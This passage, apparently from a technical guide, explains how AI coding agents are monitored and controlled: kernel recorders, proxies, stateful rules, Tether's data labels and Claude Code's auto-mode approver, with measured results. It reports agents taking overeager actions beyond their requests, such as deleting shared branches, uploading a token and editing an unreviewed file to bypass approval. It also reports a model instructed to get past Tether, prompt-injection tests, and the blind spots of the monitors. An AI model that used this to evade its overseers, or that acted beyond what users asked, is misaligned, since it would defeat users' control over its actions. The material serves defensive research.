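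Most of the tools described here also depend on Linux, while many developers run agents on macOS or Windows. On those systems, AgentSight reads the session files that agents keep, according to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation for the current version. Like other local logs, these files are weaker evidence than kernel events. osquery, an open-source monitoring tool, can record program starts and network connections on macOS through Apple's interfaces. Developers can also run the agent in a Linux virtual machine and record its system calls there.

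Encryption hides the content of most connections. A recorder can read that content at the encryption library, but only if it can find the library's functions. Claude Code and Node.js include the library in their own program files, so a recorder that checks only the system's shared copy would capture none of their content. AgentSight can find these built-in copies, but eunomia-bpf says its probes can't read the traffic of Cursor and similar editors. A program the agent downloads may also contain encryption code the recorder doesn't recognize, though the kernel would still record the address the program contacted.

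The recorder needs administrator rights, because its probes can observe every process on the machine. AgentSight runs the agent under the user's ordinary account, which makes it harder for the agent to interfere with the probes. But its `record` command saves the captured data in the current folder by default, which is often the project folder the agent is working in. The file can contain prompts, responses and request headers, so it needs the same protection as the tool-call log.

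### What a network proxy adds

A proxy that decrypts traffic can fill some of these gaps. Suppose an agent has permission to download code from GitHub. At the kernel level, downloading a library and uploading a customer's file both appear as connections to GitHub. The proxy can read the full web address, the content of the request and the server's reply, so it can allow the download and block the upload, whatever operating system the agent runs on.

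Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* recommends using eBPF to control what an agent can touch and a proxy to control what it sends. Tigera sells security software for agents, but the division makes sense. The proxy covers only the traffic that passes through it, and a kernel rule can block any connection that would bypass it. The proxy also can't identify which program on the machine made a request. The kernel's record can, if it includes each connection's local port number. The operator can match this number and the time to an entry in the proxy's log, and so trace an upload to an installation script and the script to a tool call.

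Decryption has its own drawbacks. Every program has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs cannot connect through it because they accept only the real server's certificate. The proxy can also read every password and access token that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

A database server's audit log is a better record of database commands than a web proxy's log, because a web proxy usually can't interpret the protocols that databases use. The audit log can show which commands the server executed and which account sent them. If each agent has its own account, the operator can separate its commands from everyone else's.

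## Writing rules that follow data across steps

A complete record of tool calls and system calls shows what an agent did, but a monitor also needs rules to stop harmful actions. A rule that considers one command at a time can't always separate harmful commands from harmless ones. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives an example in which a company keeps its server inventory in `data/servers.csv`. The agent may read this file for local checks and may upload a status report to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the machine. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The second upload leaks the inventory, even though its command has the same text as the first.

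A stateless rule evaluates each request on its own, so it has to allow both uploads or block both. Cedar, a policy language from AWS, works this way. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar always returns the same decision for the same request, which makes its decisions easier to audit and analyse mathematically. Stateless rules are enough for fixed prohibitions, such as the one against opening a private SSH key during a test run. A stateful rule also takes earlier events into account.

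In the study behind ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 popular repositories to measure how often developers want stateful rules. A monitor could check 29% of the policies from a single operating system event, while 38% required reading file contents and 17% concerned only the model's reasoning or style. The other 16% depended on several events, such as "Run the full test suite before committing" or a rule that data from `.env`, a file where projects often keep passwords, must not reach the network. At least one such policy appeared in 81% of the repositories, though many of these policies are about good development practice rather than security.

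### Rules about order

Some stateful rules only require that one action come before another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for enforcing such rules. The paper's main example is a shop's customer service agent, which must confirm a customer's identity before it looks up an order. In one test, an agent guarded by a second model looked up the order first and disclosed the details to someone it had not identified.

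Agent-C's language has five basic forms. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call. The shop's rule uses `Before`. For any order o, it says roughly

lookup of o at time t ⇒ identity check of o's owner at some time t′ < t.

Under this rule, the agent may look up an order only after it has identified that order's owner. A weaker rule that required only some identity check would let a customer identify herself and then ask about a stranger's order.

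When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the list of past calls and passes the list and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If no continuation of the list could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. An `After` rule might require an agent to close any file it opens. Agent-C allows the agent to open the file because the agent can still close it later, but ends the session with an error if the agent tries to finish without closing it.

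Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With it, both reached 100%, as they should, since Agent-C withholds any call that breaks a rule. It was harder to predict whether the agents would still finish their tasks, but the share they completed in line with the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

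Agent-C works with structured tool calls, whose names and arguments specify what they will do. If the shop's agent also had a shell, it could query the order database with a command instead of the lookup tool, and the rule would not apply.

### Rules over a history of events

AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, in August 2026. A Dogwood rule can depend on whether an event happened within a certain period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved, or the sum of the values. InfoQ reports that AWS offers the published interpreter for testing the language, not for production use.

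Its developers warn that such rules can easily make the mistake of counting only completed actions. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three. Adding up requested transfers instead blocks the third, which is safer, although a transfer that later fails still counts towards the limit.

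According to *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, blocking reliably prevents forbidden effects only if the monitor compares each request with the effects that have actually taken place, which normally means handling one request at a time. The first rule violates this condition. The paper also recommends keeping attempts separate from effects. If a rule forbids any unapproved request from ever occurring, one rejected request breaks it permanently, and the monitor will also block every approved request that follows. A better rule checks whether the current request is acceptable given what has already happened.

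The history must also record which task an event belongs to. In one of that paper's experiments, an agent needed approval for an incident before sending a report about it. When the events included the incident's identifier, two monitors working together blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Without it, they let one unsafe report through, because approval for one incident looked like approval for another.

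An operator could write a Dogwood rule for the inventory that forbids uploading any file to which the agent copied `servers.csv` in the past 24 hours. Sistla and colleagues point out that this rule covers only one copy. If the inventory passes through a temporary file on its way to the report, the operator needs a second rule that connects two copies, and a longer chain needs a third. If the agent has m kinds of action that can copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes

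m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Five kinds of action and chains of up to three copies already require 155. A broader rule could block the upload of anything written after the agent read the inventory. It would cover chains of any length but would also block files that have nothing to do with the inventory.

### Labels that follow data

An information-flow label is a mark such as "secret" or "untrusted" that follows data when it is copied. The monitor updates the label at every copy, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the data's history when the agent uploads it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work. The numbers AgentLoupe attaches to files spread in a similar way, but they only identify the prompt an effect came from, while a label also determines what the agent may do with the data.

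Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, uses labels with two parts. Confidentiality has four levels:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret.

Integrity has two levels, Trusted < Untrusted. When data with different labels mix, the result takes the more restrictive level for each part of the label. The symbol for this is ⊔, so Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive. The symbol ⊑ means "no more restrictive than", so Public ⊑ Sensitive is true and Sensitive ⊑ Public is false.

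Confidentiality labels protect secrets, while integrity labels limit what injected text can do. Once an agent reads a stranger's README labeled Untrusted, for example, Tether's policy refuses any later request from that agent for administrator rights. The policy doesn't need to detect an injection, because it applies after an agent reads any untrusted text, even a harmless file.

Earlier systems apply the same idea to agents with structured tools. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes CaMeL, which separates the agent's sequence of actions from outside data, and Fides, which enforces confidentiality and integrity labels as the agent runs. Sistla and colleagues note that these systems need to know in advance what each tool does. A shell command can do almost anything, so Tether has to determine what each command did.

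### How Tether checks a command

Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, runs each command before deciding whether to accept its effects. It does so in six steps:

1. Tether starts the command on a disposable layer above the real file system. The command can read existing files, but everything it writes stays in the layer.
2. strace records the system calls of the command and its child processes.
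3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request and records where it is going.
4. Tether translates these records into abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that server". There are 11 kinds.
5. The policy engine checks the actions in order and updates the labels.
6. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real disk. If not, it discards the layer.

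Tether can't wait until a command ends to check its network requests, because many programs need the server's reply before they can continue. When the proxy holds a request, Tether checks everything the command has done so far and then forwards or drops the request. Network effects are harder to contain than file changes, because if a command sends a permitted request and then breaks a rule, Tether can discard the command's file changes but can't recall the request.

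System calls show which files a process read and wrote, but not how it used their contents. So if a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether treats `b.txt` as a copy of `a.txt`, even if the script only wrote today's date. This causes some false alarms, but a script can't remove a label by rearranging the data.

The current version is a research prototype. It can read encrypted web traffic only for the simulated servers in its tests. Strace slowed the experiments, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with eBPF. ActPlane already uses eBPF to track labels and enforces its rules in the kernel while the command runs on the real file system. It can block an operation or kill the process, but it has no disposable layer, so anything the command did before the violation remains.

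### The same upload, allowed and then blocked

In the inventory example, `servers.csv` starts with the label Sensitive and the report with the label Public. The table shows how the labels change.

| Step | Abstract action | Decision | `servers.csv` afterwards | `report.txt` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | Sensitive | Public |
| The agent uploads the report | Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Allow | Sensitive | Public |
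| The agent copies the inventory over the report | Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Allow | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| The agent uploads the report again | Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Deny | Sensitive | Sensitive |

Let σ(f) be the label on the contents of file f. When the agent copies a source file s to a destination d, Tether sets

σ(d) := σ(s) ⊔ loc(d),

where loc(d) is the label of the folder that contains d. In words, the copy takes the label of the original, or a more restrictive one if the folder requires it. The old label of d disappears along with its old contents. If the agent later copied a public file over the report, the report would become Public again.

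The upload rule also needs a label for what the model has read, which Sistla and colleagues write as T. In their example policy, the agent may upload file s to an outside server only if the confidentiality part satisfies

T ⊔ σ(s) ⊑ Public.

The policy requires both the file and everything the agent has read to be public, unless the destination is approved, such as the local machine.

The rule includes T because a model can write down what it has read. The copy command in the example copies the inventory between files without displaying it, so T stays Public. If the agent had printed the inventory on the screen, T would have become Sensitive, and the rule would have blocked every later upload to an outside server, even of unrelated public files. None of Tether's current actions lowers T, so this restriction would last for the rest of the task.

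The same two formulas cover longer chains. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then to the report, each copy passes the label on, and the upload rule blocks the report as before. A status file copied from a public template remains Public, so the agent can upload it.

### The results

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two sets of recorded trajectories of agents working on realistic software and administration tasks. In the harmful trajectories, the agent also had a secret side task. The first set, MonitoringBenchHonest, has 88 main tasks and four harmful side tasks. The second, LinuxArena, has over 340 main tasks and 81 harmful side tasks in environments that resemble live production systems. Tether replayed each trajectory step by step. It used the same 24 rules for every task, but the labels and the lists of permitted files and servers varied with the task.

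For comparison, the researchers gave the same trajectories to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model decides whether a proposed tool call may run. They tested it with its default instructions and again with Tether's policy added.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful trajectories blocked | Harmless trajectories blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
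| | Auto mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
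| | Auto mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The added policy reduced auto mode's false alarms by almost two thirds, but auto mode also missed more attacks because it was inconsistent about requests to servers that the policy did not permit. Its decisions on the same trajectory could change between runs. With or without the policy, it missed attacks whose effects were not apparent from the command's text.

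The combined figures don't show how much the results differed between benchmarks. Nearly all of the attacks that auto mode missed were in MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed two of 145 attacks and raised a third as many false alarms as Tether. An operator whose work resembled LinuxArena might reasonably prefer auto mode with the policy, depending on how much harm a missed attack would do.

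Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 occurred when the agent edited a protected file that its task did not mention, sometimes because a package installation required it. Another 7 occurred when the agent contacted a server that the operator had not listed, and the remaining 17 when it read secret or sensitive files. Sistla and colleagues consider the first two groups correct denials, which a later version could turn into questions for the user. If only the 17 count as mistakes, the false-positive rate drops to 1.1%. But a developer who asked for a working project would probably consider a blocked package installation a mistake too.

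### What the 100% covers

Tether's 100% recall is for the 344 harmful trajectories that it could model. Sistla and colleagues removed trajectories that relied on services they could not simulate or that they could not replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground and fell within Tether's set of abstract actions. They do not report recall for either full benchmark.

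Some trajectories fall outside this set because someone or something has to read the content and judge its meaning. They made up 28.2% of trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena. The backdoor in the earlier refactoring example is typical. The agent had permission to edit the file and no secret moved, so a rule about data flow would have had nothing to detect. An integrity label could restrict an agent that had read an untrusted page, but it wouldn't show whether the agent's edit was a backdoor or a bug fix.

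Another 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 71.5% of LinuxArena trajectories used background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it can't yet follow data through them. Sistla and colleagues report no false-positive rate for a policy that blocks all background processes and databases. The rate would probably be high for ordinary development, where agents start web servers in the background and run tests against a local database.

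The researchers also tuned the policy's shared rules on the same benchmarks they used for the final test, so the 4.7% is probably lower than the rate on new work. A language model proposed a set of rules, the researchers ran them on benchmark trajectories, and the model revised them until they stopped blocking too much harmless work. The researchers did take each task's labels and permissions from the description of its main task, without using any information about the side task, which keeps the comparison fairer. A stronger test would tune the rules on one benchmark and measure false alarms on the other.

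Replaying old trajectories also can't show how agents would respond to a denial, because the agents produced them without Tether. In live use, an agent doing honest work might find a permitted alternative, in which case a false alarm would only delay it slightly. A harmful agent might also try another approach. The researchers tested this separately by instructing a model to get past Tether in a small artificial environment. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps it found. They again limited the test to actions within Tether's scope.

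### When a search touches a secret

Labels can spread further than the data they are meant to protect, a problem researchers call over-tainting. Suppose a developer asks an agent where a project sets its network timeout. The agent searches every file for the word "timeout" and finds one line, in `config.js`. The search also reads `.env`, which contains a password and is labeled Sensitive, so that label can spread to the result even though the result contains nothing from `.env`.

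The system calls show that the search program read `.env` and then printed something, but not that the printed line came from another file. Tether therefore records that the agent has read `.env`, and T becomes Sensitive. When the agent later tries to upload a public file to an outside server, the upload rule blocks it, although no part of the password entered the context. If `.env` had been labelled Secret, the benchmark policy would have blocked the search.

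Sistla and colleagues attribute the 17 false alarms about secret files to searches like this, and they consider the problem a basic limitation of monitoring through system calls. The same problem could affect `npm test`. If the tests load a database password from `.env` and then print their results, Tether will treat the results as derived from the password. The agent could then finish its work and pass every test but be unable to send the code to GitHub.

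An operator can avoid some of this by keeping secrets out of folders that agents search, or by hiding them with a file sandbox. A search program that can't open `.env` won't pick up the file's label. This doesn't help when a program needs the secret, as the tests do.

A monitor could also lower a label once someone has established that the output is harmless, which information-flow researchers call declassification. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of principled ways to relax labels among the gaps in current systems for agents. Tether has no such action yet because its benchmark policy did not need one, but Sistla and colleagues say that it would be easy to add. Deciding who may use it is harder, because injected text could persuade the agent to lower its own labels if it were able to. The decision to lower a label has to come from a person or from a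 program that the agent can't influence, such as one that compares the output with the known password before it clears the label.

### What the proofs guarantee

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy engine in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so proofs about a policy apply to the same policy that the monitor enforces. A language model wrote the proofs for the benchmark policy. Lean checks every step and rejects invalid ones, so these proofs are as reliable as proofs written by a person. If a claim is false, the model can instead search for a counterexample, a sequence of permitted actions that ends in a forbidden state.

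Some of the proofs concern the policy language in general. They show, for example, that adding a permissive rule can never override an existing denial, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Others establish seven properties of the benchmark policy, including that data labelled Secret never reaches an outside server and that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. These seven properties hold for sequences of actions of any length, which testing could not show. The proofs are useful because 24 rules with long lists of exceptions can interact in ways that a reviewer would miss.

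InfoQ reports that Dogwood's rules about history can't use the automated analysis that Cedar provides. Tether shows that a policy with memory can still have mathematical guarantees. But the guarantees apply to abstract actions and labels, so they depend on several assumptions about the real machine.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Tether translates every relevant system call correctly | A missed copy leaves a secret with the label Public, and the policy allows the upload |
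| The initial labels are correct | The policy treats an unlabelled secret as public |
| The kernel, disposable layer and proxy work as intended | A command could change files or send data without a check |
| The proven properties cover the harm in question | The policy allows harmful actions that move no protected data, such as a backdoor in a permitted file |

The researchers tested the first assumption by generating chains of file operations with known correct labels. They carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method and compared Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones. Both these tests and the attempts to get past Tether uncovered errors in the translation. The proofs would have been equally valid for the early version with a 40% failure rate, because they cover only what happens after the translation.

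Blocking also has to work when the monitor fails. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* lists this as one of its conditions for preventing harm, along with having every effect pass through the monitor. In the benchmark tests, Sistla and colleagues counted a trajectory as allowed if Tether ran out of time. This was reasonable for scoring and didn't affect recall, but in live use a command that the monitor can't finish checking should not take effect.

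### Where rules and labels come from

Most policies don't contain enough information for a monitor to enforce them as written. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the suite. Zheng and colleagues found that 95% of policies involving several events depended on the project or the current task. ActPlane therefore lets the agent, which has already read the repository, write the rules. In a project written in Go, one such rule kills any attempt to run `git commit` unless `go test` has succeeded first.

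An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones, especially after reading injected text. ActPlane limits the damage by fixing some rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions to these but can't remove any. In a test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, a model generated safety rules in advance, and ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. This level of prevention is useful for rules about good practice but would be a poor basis for protecting a publishing token.

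Tether's rules can stay the same from one task to the next, but someone has to label the files and servers. Unless a labelling rule says otherwise, the published policy treats every file and server as public and trusted. A secret that the operator forgets to label therefore gets no protection, and a stranger's web page counts as trusted. An operator could instead mark everything from the internet as Untrusted, but an agent would then be unable to gain administrator rights or edit protected files once it had read any online documentation, which would make many installation tasks impossible.

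The operator can take the first labels from the inventory of the agent's privileges. Each secret on the list should be labeled Secret or Sensitive, and each input that outsiders can write should be labeled Untrusted. Running the agent on ordinary work for a few weeks in a monitor mode like Prempti's would then show which labels spread too far.

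## Having a model or a person judge each action

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches" in a Git repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and deletes them. It has permission to delete branches, and no secret leaves the machine. But the developer may have meant only the branches on her own laptop. A monitor can't use rules about commands, their order or data flow to determine whether she wanted the shared branches deleted, because that depends on what she meant by the request.

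Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes this case from the company's internal log of incidents. In another incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In both cases, with no attacker involved, the agent was trying to help and took more initiative than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle vague requests. The researchers wrote 69 administration tasks based on documented incidents and tool behaviour, and phrased each in 32 ways that varied in how clearly they stated the action, the target and the possible consequences. They gave the resulting requests to five combinations of model and harness, with approval prompts switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did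 more than the task required. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or production system did little to deter them. Most of the requests were deliberately vague, so these rates don't describe ordinary work, but they show that agents often guess when they could ask for clarification.

The user or a second model, called a model approver, therefore has to compare an action with the request before the action runs.

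### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

Some tool calls never reach the approver. The harness sorts them into three tiers:

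1. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any program, such as one that allows all Python commands.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. The approver reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, connected tools and edits outside the project.

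The approver reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tools. For the branch request, with some invented details, this works out as follows:

| Part of the trajectory | Does the approver read it? |
|---|---|
| The user's request to clean up old branches | Yes |
| The command that lists the branches | Yes |
| The resulting list, with the author of each branch | No |
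| The agent's remark that nobody needs these branches | No |
| The command that deletes them | Yes, and it must decide whether this call may run |

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent could otherwise talk the approver into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the tool results because injected text usually arrives in them. If a web page tells an agent to send the project's passwords to an outside server, the approver can refuse the upload without reading the page, because the user never asked for it.

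The approver doesn't see tool results, so it can't check where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user didn't name, the approver can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback after testing the alternatives. Showing the approver the agent's prose and tool results as well made it worse at recognizing overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

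The approver's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or bypassing a review, and a few exceptions. The approver is supposed to judge a command by what it would do, however it is worded, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. An organization can list trusted repositories, storage and domains. The default is to trust only the current repository.

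The decision has two stages. In the first, the approver gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. If it blocks the call, the second stage examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. The second stage can therefore reverse a mistaken block, but it never reviews calls that the first stage mistakenly allowed.

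When the approver denies a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the process instead.

A separate detector supports the approver by scanning tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. The approver also reviews any task that the agent hands to a second agent, because the first agent's instructions would appear in the second agent's trajectory as if they came from a user. The approver reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but by then it can only warn.

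### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the approver on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 overeager actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Data thefts missed (1,000) |
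|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage let through about 95% of the harmless calls that the first had stopped, but also about 11% of the overeager actions. Without the second stage, the approver would have interrupted ordinary work about 20 times as often.

At a false-denial rate of 0.4%, an approver that reviews 100 calls per session will wrongly deny at least one call in about a third of sessions, assuming its errors are independent. After most false denials, the agent needs only one more attempt, because a denial doesn't end the session. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and other calls that skip the approver. If they do, the rate among the calls the approver reviews is higher than 0.4%.

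The 17% miss rate represents about nine actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If people overlook the same kinds of action as the approver does, the true miss rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The approver is therefore weakest at deciding what a request covers, which is the judgement it is needed for.

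### How well people do

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before most edits and commands. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its August figures. Many had stopped answering prompts altogether, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Security specialists use the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop reading permission prompts after seeing many harmless ones. A high approval rate is weak evidence of it, because a careful reader would also approve most prompts. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed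 to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command did not run either way.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which gives the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
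| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining the testers' decisions with auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The experiment probably also made the approver's task too easy. It replaced the agent's real request with a clearly dangerous command, which is easier to recognize than an overeager action, because overeager actions resemble the user's task. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the experiment, and an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic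 was also testing its own product, and published the result when it made that product the default.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how common such harm is overall.

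These findings are good evidence that a user clicking through prompts provides little protection. They don't show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Tests by outsiders

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into real coding trajectories. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the approver, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the approver's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

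Trajectory Labs tested indirect prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. It wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as sending out sensitive data. Codex has its own approver, called Auto-review.

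| Agent | With the model approver | With permission checks switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three models | 0% for each model | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The result for Claude Code shows little about how well its approver works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. If each of the three models made 720 attempts without the approver, 0.09% is two successful attacks in 2,160. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it reduced successful attacks on Codex by about two thirds.

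The scenarios were new to Anthropic, but Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they might be less effective than attacks designed for the models in the test. The ten runs of a scenario are not independent, and although no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, the true success rate could still be around 4%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures. Both companies' agents used a browser connection from Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

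Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. The AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that injected code could run under automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex.

### The test with an 81% miss rate

The worst published result for auto mode comes from a test with no attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. For each request, they listed in advance which objects the agent was allowed to change. Other objects had similar names. For example, a request to cancel the user's old job for ticket 4812 covered `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

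The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected objects outside the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the approver reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the approver | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

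When the agent couldn't find the usual program for removing a stored file, it edited a list of stored files in the project folder, where edits need no review. Even a perfect approver would have missed these 51 edits, which were 36% of the unauthorized actions.

This partly reflects the artificial setup, since editing a local list would not normally delete anything from a real storage service. But some projects keep files that control servers and networks, and edits to them can take effect when another program applies them. Operators of such projects should require approval for edits to those files, or at least for the command that applies them.

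The approver also did badly on the actions it reviewed. All the branch deletions went through Git commands, and it allowed 17 of the 22 unauthorized ones. Anthropic's description gives deleting remote branches after a vague request as an example of what auto mode should block, so the approver evidently doesn't always follow its instructions.

Auto mode also made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent completed 32.8% of requests safely with auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks off. The rate rose the most for requests to restart services, from 43.8% to 59.4%, because the approver stopped unauthorized restarts of production services. It also blocked many restarts the user had authorized.

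Ji and colleagues used one model and ran each request once. Another model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action was authorized. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would barely have changed the overall rate.

### Why the results differ

The miss rates don't contradict each other, because each test used a different kind of harmful action.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions | Share missed |
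|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial thefts | Sending sensitive data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, experiment with testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, overeager actions | Real actions that went beyond a request | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | Changes to the wrong one of several similar objects | 70.3% |

The approver misses more when the danger is less apparent from the command. Uploading a password to an unfamiliar server is wrong for almost any request. Cancelling one of two similar jobs may be right or wrong depending on who owns it, and that information is usually in a tool result, which the approver doesn't read. Removing tool results protects the approver from injected text but also hides some of the facts it needs. (On the harmful trajectories that Sistla and colleagues used to test Tether, many of which involved secrets or unfamiliar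 servers, auto mode missed 8.4%.)

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the approver might miss risky actions if it lacked information about the environment or if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji and colleagues deliberately created both conditions in what they call a stress test, and they say its rates are not comparable with the 17% from real sessions.

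The harness could supply the missing facts without passing on text from outsiders. For example, it could look up who owns a job and give the approver only the owner's account name. Auto mode has similarly begun to give the approver the state of the repository before a Git command that could discard work, and to indicate whether the destination is public or private before a push. The results of Ji and colleagues are for the April 2026 version, which may have lacked these checks.

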